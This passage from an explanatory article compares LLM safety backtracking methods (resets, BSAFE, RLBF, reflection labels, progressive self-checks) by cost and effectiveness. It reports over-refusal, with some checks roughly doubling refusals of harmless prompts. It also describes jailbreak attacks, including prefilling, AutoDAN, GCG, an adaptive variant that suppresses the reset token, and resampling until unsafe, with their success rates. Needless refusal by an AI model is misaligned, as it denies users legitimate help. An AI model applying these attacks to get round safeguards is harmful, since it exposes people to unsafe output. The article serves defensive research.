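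The reset model's 2.8 per cent is more impressive than it looks. Giving Llama two tries did worse than that, although both answers would be unsafe only about 2.1 per cent of the time if every harmful prompt had the same 14.4 per cent chance of an unsafe answer. A prompt that gets one unsafe answer must therefore be likely to get another. Trying again from scratch helps little with such prompts, whereas a reset model can still see its discarded draft while it writes the replacement.

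The claim that resampling is much less efficient holds if the operator always generates two answers, which roughly doubles the work on every request, including harmless ones. But an operator with a safety classifier could generate the second answer only when the classifier flags the first. Llama's baseline would then need a second try on about 14 per cent of the harmful prompts, each time after a complete unsafe answer. The reset model restarts on about half of those prompts, after a draft roughly a quarter as long. By this rough estimate, the two methods waste similar numbers of tokens, not counting the computation needed to run the classifier.

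A user can also resample, by repeating a prompt until the model gives an unsafe answer. After ten tries per prompt, the baseline Llama model had given at least one unsafe answer to 66 per cent of the prompts, and the reset model to 16 per cent. For Gemma, the figures were over 80 per cent for the baseline and 39 per cent for the reset model.

### Resets under attack

Deliberate attacks show more clearly how much resets help. Some make the model reset more often than plain harmful prompts do, and others less often. Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks. Prefilling starts the model's response with the first words of a compliant answer. AutoDAN rewrites long, hand-made jailbreak prompts, and GCG searches for a string of near-gibberish to append to the request. The fourth, designed for this study, extends GCG to search for a string that also keeps the reset token improbable throughout the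 answer. It takes up to an hour on an H100 for each prompt.

| Attack on Llama | Success against the baseline | Success against the reset model | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

Prefilling is close to the ideal case, since the model resets almost every time and almost always recovers. Under AutoDAN, only 15.5 per cent of the answers had no reset, yet 37 per cent were unsafe, so at least 21.5 per cent were unsafe after a reset. In at least a quarter of its resets, then, the model discarded a draft and still wrote an unsafe answer. On Gemma, the same attack triggered a reset only 23.5 per cent of the time and succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

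Zhang and colleagues mention that this gap could be closed simply by sending a fixed refusal whenever the model resets and discarding whatever it writes next. This would also save tokens, because the model wouldn't need to generate a second answer. But at present, when the model resets unnecessarily on the question about botulism in canned beans, the user waits briefly and then gets a good answer. With a fixed refusal, every such reset on a harmless request would become an over-refusal.

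### A later test on a reasoning model

Zhang and colleagues used no over-refusal test set, and their two models are tiny by 2026 standards. They deliberately started with models that had no previous safety training. A leading commercial model already refuses most requests that are plainly harmful, so it would have fewer unsafe drafts to discard. If it reset just as often, a larger share of its resets would discard safe drafts.

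*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap. It applies the reset method to a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The reset model serves as a comparison for the paper's own method, RECAP, which starts a model off with deliberately bad reasoning (reckless for harmful requests, overcautious for harmless ones) and rewards it for recovering. The researchers therefore had a reason to hope the reset model would do badly, but they are unlikely to have misunderstood the reset method, because Jianfeng Chi co-wrote both this paper and the earlier reset study.

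| Model | Safe answers: StrongREJECT | Safe answers: StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning inserted | Safe answers: Fortress | Helpfulness: XSTest | Helpfulness: harmless Fortress prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| Reset method | 84.4 | 67.5 | 78.5 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

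(StrongREJECT contains plainly harmful requests. Fortress, from the company Scale AI, contains expert-written adversarial ones with a harmless subset.)

The reset model scores 15 points below the original on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score by 12 points and supervised fine-tuning without resets lowered it by 10, so the resets shouldn't be blamed for the whole drop. The 3-point gap between the reset model and ordinary reinforcement learning amounts to seven or eight questions out of 250, which could be chance. Peng and colleagues also compare a model trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO against one trained with reinforcement learning, so even a real gap might come from the training method. They lack the control that Zhang and colleagues had, a model given the same training without the reset token.

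RECAP's scores suggest that some of the lost helpfulness is avoidable. Its training includes harmless requests on which the model begins too cautiously and has to switch to answering. None of the pairs in the original reset training shows a model starting to refuse a harmless request and then recovering.

Resets also protected this model less well than the earlier results suggested. With flawed reasoning inserted, it was safe less often than the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, although the original reset models had resisted most prefilling attacks. Perhaps a long stretch of plausible reasoning is harder to recognise as unsafe than an opening such as "Sure, I'm happy to help". On Fortress, however, the reset model did better than the ordinary reinforcement learning model by almost 10 points.

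Peng and colleagues don't report how often their reset model restarted or how long users would have waited. The wait could matter a great deal for a reasoning model. If a reset came after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, on a server that takes 20 milliseconds per token, the user would have waited 20 seconds for reasoning that was then discarded. Later research on recovery doesn't settle how often models restart. *Self-ReSET*, for example, measures how often a model reaches a safe answer after its reasoning has turned unsafe, which excludes spurious restarts, where the reasoning was still safe.

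## Is it cheaper to delete only the unsafe passage?

Deleting only the unsafe passage wastes far fewer tokens than a reset when the passage comes late in a long answer. It saves little when an answer becomes unsafe in its first few words, and BSAFE, an early design for local backtracking, can then waste more tokens than a reset.

The resets that Zhang and colleagues timed took about two seconds each, but the discarded drafts were probably short. Suppose a model has written 1,000 tokens of a guide to staff training when it adds a 20-token sentence insulting older workers. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits 20 seconds after a reset for the model to get back to the same point. Deleting only the sentence wastes less than half a second of writing.

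A restart also gives the model another chance to slip. Suppose each sentence has a chance *p* of being unsafe, independently of the others, and the model always notices at the end of the sentence. To finish an answer of *n* safe sentences, it has to write on average

**with resets: (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (p × (1 − p)^n) sentences**

**with local backtracking: n / (1 − p) sentences**

If *p* is 1 per cent, a model has to write 83 sentences to produce a 60-sentence answer with resets, and 61 with local backtracking. For a 300-sentence answer, the totals are about 1,900 and 303. The independence assumption may overstate the total for resets, since a model that can still see its discarded draft could avoid repeating the mistake. Even so, the waste from resets grows much faster than the length of the answer.

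### Copying the passage: BSAFE

Sel and colleagues released BSAFE in March 2025 for this sort of case. A BSAFE model writes normally until it detects an unsafe passage. It then emits a backtrack token for the policy at issue, such as toxicity, and copies the passage word for word. After that it emits a replace token, writes a safe substitute and continues the answer from there. Because each policy has its own token, an operator can use a logit bias to make one kind of correction less likely without changing the others. A medical research service might do this with the policy on health information.

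Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, wrote the training data, which consists of 128,000 questions with answers that start well, drift into harmful text and then correct it. Training rewards a model for producing the backtrack token, the copy, the replacement and the text that follows, but not for writing the harmful passage in the first place.

BSAFE was also safer than resetting when an answer turned toxic partway through. Sel and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 2 9B on 100 partly written answers that began helpfully and then turned toxic. The attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time against the standard model, 45 per cent against a reset model and 9 per cent against BSAFE. The test probably exaggerates the gap because it closely resembles BSAFE's training data.

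### Counting instead of copying: RLBF

The group's later method, Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback (RLBF), appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and as a preprint in February 2026. It omits the copy and has the model emit a token for the category of violation, followed by the number of tokens to delete. Software then removes that many tokens from the end of the visible answer, and the model continues from there.

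In an example from the BSAFE prompts, a model asked how a good leader operates writes a harmless opening sentence about vision and teamwork, then "He is smart and confident." The corrected sentence is "They are smart and confident." If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the opening has 52 tokens and each version of the second sentence has 6.

| Tokens generated | Reset | BSAFE | RLBF |
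|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Unsafe sentence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Signal | 1 | 8 (two special tokens and the copy) | 2 (category and count) |
| Opening sentence again | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **117** | **72** | **66** |
| **Token overhead** | **59** | **14** | **8** |

More generally, if *k* is the number of good tokens before the unsafe passage and *m* is the length of the passage, the overhead is k + m + 1 for a reset, 2m + 2 for BSAFE and m + 2 for RLBF. (The count may take two or three tokens in models that split numbers into digits.)

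BSAFE therefore wastes more tokens than a reset whenever the unsafe passage is at least as long as the good text before it. If an answer is unsafe from the first word and the model detects this after 40 tokens, a reset wastes 41 tokens, BSAFE 82 and RLBF 42.

Early corrections like this may be common on plainly harmful requests. Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens in a trained RLBF model and tested it on harmful requests from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model gave unsafe answers to 18 per cent of the requests with backtracking blocked throughout, 7 per cent with it blocked only in the middle of the answer, and 1 per cent with it fully available. So 11 of the 17 percentage points of improvement came without backtracking in the middle. If those corrections were mostly near the start, a reset would have used about as much computation as deleting only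 the unsafe passage.

### How much time does the shorter command save?

Sel and colleagues report that, compared with BSAFE, RLBF saves 72.6 tokens per triggered correction and BSAFE+, a version that uses improved training data but no reinforcement learning, saves 68.3.

By the formulas above, the saving should roughly equal the length of the copied passage. The average correction therefore seems to delete around 70 tokens, or two or three sentences, which is much more than the single word or short sentence in the published examples. RLBF still generates those 70 tokens before deleting them, so it roughly halves the overhead of a BSAFE correction, from nearly 150 tokens to about 75.

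The researchers estimate that the shorter command saves 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models, which implies only about 20 to 29 tokens per second. Many models now run much faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 tokens per second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's model. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)*, a June 2026 ranking, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 358. At the slow end, Willison (2025) quotes a developer who ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, on two desktop computers at 15 tokens per second.

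| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Time saved by RLBF's shorter command | Time to rewrite 1,000 good tokens after a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking on two desktop computers | 15 | 4.8 s | 67 s |
| A speed within the researchers' implied range | 25 | 2.9 s | 40 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 1.4 s | 19 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 0.9 s | 13 s |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | 132 | 0.55 s | 7.6 s |
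| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 0.2 s | 2.8 s |

(The savings for BSAFE+ are about 6 per cent smaller. All of these figures assume that the model on each row would make corrections of the same length.)

On a fast model, hardly anyone would notice whether a correction copies or counts. A late reset would still be noticeable.

### What can go wrong with a count

To delete the right amount, an RLBF model has to count how many tokens ago the unsafe passage began. Language models aren't naturally good at this sort of counting. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, when they trained models to repair security flaws in code as the models wrote it. They tried having the model give the line numbers of the flawed code, but found this highly unstable, with numbers that sometimes ran past the end of the program.

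They chose copying instead, but that also produced errors. When the model could copy freely, 36 of its 355 copies, about 10 per cent, didn't match any text in the code. They fixed this by restricting the model at each step to tokens that continue some string already in the code.

RLBF may count better than those models did, since it only has to count back from its current position and gets practice during reinforcement learning. Its low attack success rates suggest that it usually removes the harmful part. But those rates wouldn't reveal a count that was off by one or two, which might leave a stray word behind or cut off the end of a good sentence.

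Copying the unsafe passage takes fewer tokens than giving a count when the model notices a short problem late, because a count also removes everything after the passage. If the model notices a 10-token problem 100 tokens late, it has to delete and rewrite 100 good tokens. Yang and colleagues' software replaces the copied text in place and keeps what follows, so the same correction would need only the 10-token copy, the replacement and five special tokens.

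Another choice is whether to remove the deleted text from the model's context. According to *SequenceMatch* (2023), which describes an earlier model with a backspace action, deleting the last few tokens requires no recomputation, because the software can restore the state it saved before them. RLBF instead keeps the deleted text in the cache, where a passage of this length uses very little memory.

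### What the reward encourages

During reinforcement learning, another language model acts as a critic. It reads the model's answers and marks any violations, and the model receives these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes safe text and doesn't backtrack | +1 |
| Writes unsafe text, backtracks and replaces it safely | +1 |
| Backtracks when nothing was unsafe | −0.5 |
| Leaves unsafe text in the answer | −1 |

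These values give the 43 per cent threshold described earlier, above which backtracking is worthwhile. The threshold isn't very sensitive to the penalty for needless backtracks. If that penalty is *c*, the threshold is (1 + c) / (3 + c), so doubling the penalty from 0.5 to 1 raises the threshold only to 50 per cent.

The threshold depends more on how well the model can repair its mistakes. If only half of its corrections worked, and a failed correction scored −1, the threshold would be 60 per cent. On an ordinary question about canning beans, the chance that a passage is unsafe should be far below all of these thresholds. A model that judges the risk accurately would almost never backtrack there, so frequent backtracking would more likely come from misjudging risk than from a lenient penalty.

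The reward is the same for a clean answer and a corrected one, so training does little to discourage unsafe text that the model can reliably fix afterwards, even though every correction wastes tokens. Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid unsafe text, but their test with backtracking blocked only weakly supports this. In that test, the RLBF model was unsafe on 18 per cent of the LMSYS requests, compared with 24 per cent for the original model and 22 per cent for one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

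The four rewards also don't depend on how much the model deletes. Removing 200 tokens to correct one word earns the same reward as removing five, which might partly explain why the average deletion is so long.

The critic's definition of a violation is also broad. In one example from its instructions, an answer about what a registered nurse does, the critic marks "She often collaborates" as a violation and changes it to "They often collaborate". Many operators would want that edit, but it teaches the model to backtrack on innocent requests, and the reward doesn't count those backtracks as needless.

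An otherwise idle H100 running an 8-billion-weight model generates 72.6 tokens in about 0.36 seconds, so the token savings alone would offset the roughly 800 GPU hours of training per model only after about 8 million corrections, and many more on a busy server that handles requests in batches. Safety is the better argument for RLBF, which was unsafe on 1 to 2 per cent of the LMSYS requests, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for BSAFE+.

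### Worse answers without any backtracking

Training a model to backtrack can make its answers worse even when it never backtracks. Sel and colleagues compared a standard model's answers with those of models trained on the two sets of correction data. The model trained on the original BSAFE data won 28.2 per cent of the comparisons, while the one trained on BSAFE+ data won 49.4 per cent, or about half.

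The likely reason is the quality of the text around the corrections. For BSAFE, one model generated the question, the answer, the harmful sentences and the corrections all at once, at a high temperature of 1.5 to get variety. A model trained on such answers learns to write like them. BSAFE+ inserts a violation into a coherent, safe answer, so the model learns from better text.

The original BSAFE tests did not detect this loss. They covered only two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, where scores stayed within half a point of the standard models' scores. The training data also included the practice portions of both sets, so the steady scores are even less surprising. A developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that BSAFE did not reduce helpfulness.

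### How often does it backtrack on harmless requests?

Sel and colleagues tested models trained with RLBF on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), and all the scores were within 0.3 points of the original models'. They take this as a sign that the models backtrack mainly when something is unsafe. They report no over-refusal test, such as XSTest or OR-Bench, and no rate of backtracking on benign requests.

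The scores are weak evidence for that, because a model could delete a correct step in a calculation, write it again and still get full marks. GSM8K and MATH are also among the benchmarks least likely to trigger a spurious backtrack, because the instructions for making the BSAFE+ data exclude questions about mathematics and coding, and the critic ignores mathematical mistakes.

The critic's instructions contain one safeguard against over-refusal, which is to treat a refusal of a normal question as a fault and correct it. This could make RLBF more helpful on questions that only sound dangerous, but none of the four tests would show it.

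Without knowing how often the model backtracks on benign prompts, nobody can convert the tokens saved per correction into tokens saved per answer. If each correction wastes 75 tokens, backtracking in 1 per cent of answers would add an average of 0.75 tokens per answer, and backtracking in 10 per cent would add 7.5.

How often a model revises its work can vary widely with the type of prompt. The main code-repair model of Yang and colleagues revised its work on 19 per cent of prompts designed to invite security flaws, but only once on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. On the security prompts, its average output was 219.9 tokens, compared with 205.4 for the original model. If revisions account for the whole difference, each revised answer took about 76 extra tokens. A third of the 40 revisions the researchers inspected had nothing to do with security and mostly tidied the code.

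Adding preference training with DPO made the model revise about three times as often but left its security about the same. Noisier training data also led to more revisions without a clear gain in security.

Needless deletions are fairly easy to measure. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained small models to write and edit text by moving a cursor, with a delete action that removes one token at a time. The models deleted the last token 85 to 87 per cent of the time when it was a mistaken repetition, and 1 to 4 per cent of the time when it was correct. For RLBF, a tester could run the model on ordinary requests and count how many answers contain a backtracking command.

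## What do regular safety checks add to every answer?

Regular checks run in every answer, unlike backtracking, so the person asking about home-canned beans also waits for them. A check of three or four tokens adds only a few per cent to a long answer. Checks in full sentences can add a third, although further training can remove most of that. Some checks add no text but still slow the model considerably.

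### A label every hundred words

In Safety Reflection Pretraining, a method from Li and colleagues, the model labels the request and then each segment of up to 100 words. The label for safe text consists of an opening marker, the word "Safe" and a closing marker. A label for unsafe text also names a category, such as violence.

Li and colleagues don't report how many tokens this adds, so the figures below are estimates that assume four tokens per label, 1.3 tokens per English word (a common rule of thumb), and an average of 85 words per segment.

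| Length of answer | Labels | Extra tokens | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2 | 8 | 31% |
| 100 words | 3 | 12 | 9% |
| 400 words | 6 | 24 | 5% |
| 2,000 words | 25 | 100 | 4% |

The checks add a high percentage to very short answers, but eight tokens take only about 40 milliseconds for a model with 8 billion weights on an otherwise idle H100. The label on the request delays the first useful token by about 20 milliseconds, which nobody would notice.

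The estimate would be too low if the model labelled its text more often than once every 85 words. In one published example, an attacker forced the model to begin a reply about tax fraud, and the model wrote an "unsafe" label after one 11-word sentence. Li and colleagues don't report how often labels come this early in ordinary answers.

### Checking less often

An operator could save tokens by using longer segments. Li and colleagues trained small models of 360 million weights with segments of at most 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words, then attacked the models with prefilling and GCG. The table shows how often each model complied unsafely, along with token counts calculated for full-length segments.

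| Longest segment | Extra tokens in a 600-word answer | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 requests | GCG, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 28 | 21.2% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 200 words | 16 | 27.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% |
| 300 words | 12 | 39.4% | 24.2% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 words | 8 | 33.0% | 6.4% | 23.8% |

The model with 100-word segments was the safest under all three attacks, but safety did not decline steadily as segments got longer. With prefilling, unsafe compliance rose to 39.4 per cent at 300 words and fell to 33.0 per cent at 1,000. On the DirectHarm4 requests, the model with the longest segments was almost as safe as the one with the shortest.

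Some of this may be chance. In the prefilling test, the gap between 300-word and 1,000-word segments is 21 answers out of 330, and the results show only one model per segment length. A model trained with 1,000-word segments checks its answers less often, but it also gets far fewer labels during training. The results therefore don't show what would happen if a model trained with 100-word segments skipped some of its checks.

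Longer segments between checks seem a poor trade-off. Lengthening them from 100 words to 1,000 saves only 20 tokens on a 600-word answer, less than 3 per cent of the answer.

False alarms are a better reason to check less often. The model ends its answer after an "unsafe" label, so one false alarm cuts a good answer short. If each label had a one in a thousand chance of being a false alarm, the model would cut short 0.6 per cent of answers with six labels and about 2.5 per cent of answers with 25.

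Li and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate per label, but they tested how well their main model, which has 1.7 billion weights, classifies complete responses from safety benchmarks. It flagged 91.2 per cent of the unsafe responses, and 94.9 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. They also trained a second model that learned the labels only in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from example conversations. That model flagged 80.4 per cent of the unsafe responses, and 97.8 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe. These figures imply that the main model wrongly flagged about 2.7 times as many safe responses as the second model.

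The labels seem to do little harm on ordinary requests. The main model scored 96.0 per cent for helpfulness on the 300 Alpaca prompts, against 93.7 per cent for the baseline, so at most 12 answers can have been lost to false alarms, unless the judge accepted some that stopped early. The labelled model did slightly worse than the baseline in comparisons of answer quality and slightly better at following instructions, but both differences could be due to chance. But Alpaca prompts mostly call for short answers, so this is weak evidence about answers with 25 labels.

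### The cost of teaching the labels

A label takes the same number of tokens to write however the model learned it, but the cost of teaching it varies a great deal. Adding labels to the post-training examples is far cheaper than adding them to 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, and it provides most of the protection. With prefilling, Li and colleagues found these rates of unsafe compliance for the model with 1.7 billion weights:

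| Where the training text had labels | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining alone made no difference, probably because the model then went through post-training without any.

Li and colleagues also tried a longer reflection, which adds a hint of up to about 15 words on what the next segment should cover. By the same arithmetic, this could raise the overhead on a long answer from about 4 per cent to about 20 per cent. Unsafe compliance under prefilling fell from 7.5 to 0.3 per cent. The model was helpful on 92.7 per cent of the Alpaca prompts, ten fewer prompts than with plain labels, though this difference could also be due to chance.

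By a rough estimate, preparing the pretraining text took several times as much computation as training a model with 1.7 billion weights on it. Li and colleagues used a model with 20 billion weights to write the hints, and their software for producing labels and hints needs about 3,200 hours on Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, for 100 billion tokens. Pretraining the smaller model on that much text would take about 700 hours on the same chip, assuming six arithmetic operations per weight per token and a chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

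The proportion would be much smaller for a large model, because preparing the text takes the same amount of computation regardless of the size of the model trained on it. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might also need labels in only the last part of their pretraining text.

### Reflections in full sentences

A REFLECTOR model writes longer reflections at no fixed interval. Ma and colleagues measured the average length of its answers and the time per answer on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and on GSM8K mathematics problems.

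| Version of the model | StrongREJECT: tokens | StrongREJECT: seconds | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 296 | 0.235 | 228 | 0.201 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 392 | 0.301 | 251 | 0.238 |
| After reinforcement learning | 303 | 0.249 | 237 | 0.219 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers a third longer on harmful requests and a tenth longer on mathematics. After reinforcement learning, they were only 2 per cent longer than the original model's on harmful requests and 4 per cent longer on mathematics, and they took 6 and 9 per cent more time to produce.

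The times are useful for comparing the three versions, but they probably don't show how long a user would wait. The original model's 296 tokens in 0.235 seconds work out to about 1,260 tokens per second, roughly six times what an H100 can generate for a single request to a model of this size. Ma and colleagues may have divided the time for a whole batch by the number of answers in it.

The reflections may also be longer than the StrongREJECT result suggests. The original model complied with many of these requests and scored 40.5 per cent for safety, compared with 89.3 per cent after reinforcement learning. Replacing long harmful answers with short refusals could have offset much of the text that the reflections added.

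GSM8K avoids this problem because it contains nothing to refuse. On that benchmark, the final model used about nine extra tokens per answer. Some of those tokens are useful. In one example, the original model answered a question about a discounted coat with just a letter, as if it were multiple choice, while the trained model noted that it first had to work out the intermediate prices. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.5 to 90.2 per cent, although other parts of the training may have contributed, since the reward model's instructions also covered grading mathematics.

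### Why reinforcement learning may shorten the reflections

The reward doesn't penalise length, so it is not obvious why the answers became shorter. Ma and colleagues think the model internalised the reflection and so needed to write less of it out. As evidence, they report that the model stayed almost as safe when they blocked the special token that opens a reflection. Its success rate against one indirect attack, which hides a harmful request inside a puzzle, fell only from 92.3 to 90.8 per cent.

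This evidence is fairly weak, because a model can write the same reflection without the special token. In another test, the trained model wrote a reflection in 85 per cent of the cases where it resisted a plain harmful request. Reflections were therefore still common after reinforcement learning, so the savings more likely came from shorter reflections or less text around them.

The model's training data suggests a simpler explanation. For supervised fine-tuning, Ma and colleagues cut off harmful answers at random points and had GPT-5 write a reflection to follow each one. A model that imitates these examples learns to write a good deal of harmful text before it reflects, and to write reflections about as long as GPT-5's.

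In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and earns 1 point if the final output is harmless, plus 0.3 if it also reflected. A one-line reflection earns the same bonus as a long one, so the reward gives no benefit for the extra length. Recovery may also be easier if the model stops before it has written much harmful text. Ma and colleagues don't count the tokens in the reflections separately, so this explanation remains untested.

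A larger bonus can reduce the quality of ordinary answers. When Ma and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, the score on MMLU-Pro fell from 45.2 to 42.2 per cent, and the score on AdvGLUE, a test of language understanding with deliberately tricky wording, fell from 68.3 to 60.0 per cent.

The paper doesn't report how often the model reflects on harmless requests. The model's perfect score on XSTest covers only the benchmark's 200 unsafe questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly refuses harmless ones.

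### Checks that add no text

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) presents a different approach, Progressive Self-Reflection, which doesn't require training the language model. Every 32 tokens, software pauses the answer and gives the model a sentence to complete, ending with "The text [answer so far] is". The software then compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word. If "harmless" is at least as likely, it removes the sentence and the answer continues. Otherwise, it returns to the last point that passed a check and either tries again or gives a safe reply.

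The number of checks needed depends on the attack. The table gives results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. HExPHI is a set of harmful requests with a prefilled harmful opening, and the language-game attack wraps a harmful request in a game.

| Checks per answer | HExPHI: unsafe answers | Language game: unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 88.6% | 79.8% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 85.2% | 79.3% |
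| 2 | 9.9% | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 6.6% | 60.3% | 81.7% |
| Every 32 tokens to the end | 5.9% | 46.2% | 80.7% |

A single check provides more than 90% of the possible improvement on HExPHI, where the harm is visible from the start. One check does very little against the language game, but each increase in the number of checks helps. Phan and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 256 tokens and found that 16 balanced safety and speed better than their original 32.

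In principle, each check should take little more time than writing one token, because the model can read the added words in one pass and needs to make only one prediction. One check every 32 tokens would then add a few per cent to the time an answer takes.

### Predicting how many checks a request needs

A fixed number of checks is wasteful on harmless requests, so Phan and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to predict how many each request needs. The network's input is the language model's internal representation of the request and the first few words of the answer. To create the training data, they ran the checks on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded how many it took to detect harm, with zero as the correct number for harmless prompts.

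They measured safety with a prefilling attack and speed with SamSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise.

| Model | Schedule | Attack success rate | Time on SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One check | 10% | 4,822 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Predicted number | 8% | 4,000 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two checks | About 3% | Nearly 4,220 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Predicted number | Below 3% | 2,752 s |

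The predictor saved 17 per cent of the time on Llama and about 35 per cent on Qwen, with no loss of safety.

The same figures show that fixed checks took much longer than they should have. Llama took 4,000 seconds with the predictor and can't have taken longer without any checks, so one check per answer must have added at least a fifth to its running time. On Qwen, two checks must have added at least half. The summaries are probably short, which makes each check a larger share of the work, and false alarms may have forced some rewriting.

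The software may also have reprocessed the whole answer so far at each check, because the sentence it gives the model contains a copy of that text. If so, 16 checks on a 512-token answer would mean processing about 4,350 tokens. Placing the question after the existing text would avoid this, since the model could reuse its cache.

A safety check can work without the added question. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads a safety score from the internal state of a large model while that model is already checking text drafted by a smaller, faster one. With the check in place, drafting still made answers to harmless requests 2.06 times as fast, and Xu and colleagues call the check's overhead negligible.

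### What the predictor and the checks get wrong

Phan and colleagues don't report how often their predictor is wrong. Its training penalises predicting too many checks as much as predicting too few, although too many wastes time and too few can let harmful text through. Suppose a request is equally likely to be harmless and need no checks, or to be an attack that needs four. Predicting two checks minimises the expected squared error, but two would be too few to catch the attack.

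The harmless prompts in the training data were mathematics and science questions, which rarely sound dangerous, so the predictor could easily trigger too many checks on the question about botulism in canned beans. The user would wait a little longer but still get an answer, as long as the checks classified the text as harmless.

The checks also make mistakes. They can detect only what the model can identify as harmful, and an attack that disguises requests as encrypted code succeeded against Llama 60.5 per cent of the time even with checks throughout the answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can also cause needless backtracking. Some of the apparent misses are not errors, though. For example, one supposedly malicious prompt asks how to use tax shelters to reduce taxable income, and the model sensibly suggests retirement accounts.

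Phan and colleagues used exam questions and summaries to measure the effect on harmless requests, but these are poor tests of over-refusal. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) used 2,885 harmless prompts and 2,500 harmful ones. They applied the checks to the reasoning that four models produce before answering.

They also tested SafeRemind, a method from *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) that inserts safety reminders into the model's reasoning only at certain moments. SafeRemind measures how uncertain the model is about its next words and inserts a reminder when the uncertainty over a sentence drops below a threshold, which suggests that the model has settled on a course. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, followed by the share of harmless requests it refused.

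| Model | No checks | Progressive Self-Reflection | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% |

Regular checks made Olmo and Phi safer, but over-refusal roughly doubled. They had almost no effect on Qwen and made GPT-OSS slightly less safe. The high refusal rates without checks suggest that many of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, so the rates in everyday use would probably be lower. The checks may work less well on reasoning than on answers, because reasoning about whether a request is dangerous has to mention the danger.

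SafeRemind, which intervenes only at selected moments, still caused about as much over-refusal as regular checks on Olmo and Phi, and more on the other two models. Its designers say it adds no inference overhead, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. This is true of deciding when to intervene, but the model still has to process each reminder and write any reasoning that follows from it.

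Stopping the checks after the first correction also saves time. *CARE* (2025) describes a system in which a separate guard model checks the text and software rolls back anything unsafe. A variant that stops after one correction cuts the average wait by 30 to 40 per cent, to about 40 tokens. The rest of the answer then goes unchecked, so any later unsafe text reaches the user.

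## Does safety training make reasoning models think longer?

Safety training can make a reasoning model think longer about risky requests and less about everything else. On hard science and mathematics questions, most of the safety-trained models that researchers have measured write less than they did before the training. This saves time and computation, but these models usually get more of the hardest problems wrong.

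A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and chat products usually hide that text. Any safety reasoning in the working makes the user wait longer. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, train a model to add a block of text between the working and the answer. The model uses this block to judge whether the request is risky, check whether the working took the risk into account, and set out what the answer should do. A 200-token block would add about a second for an 8-billion-weight model on an idle H100.

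Fine-tuning on safety examples can instead shorten a model's reasoning, because the examples are often short. A model needs only a few sentences to recognise a request for a bomb recipe. Fine-tuning also teaches a model where to stop, so a model that sees only short examples may learn to stop early on a physics problem too.

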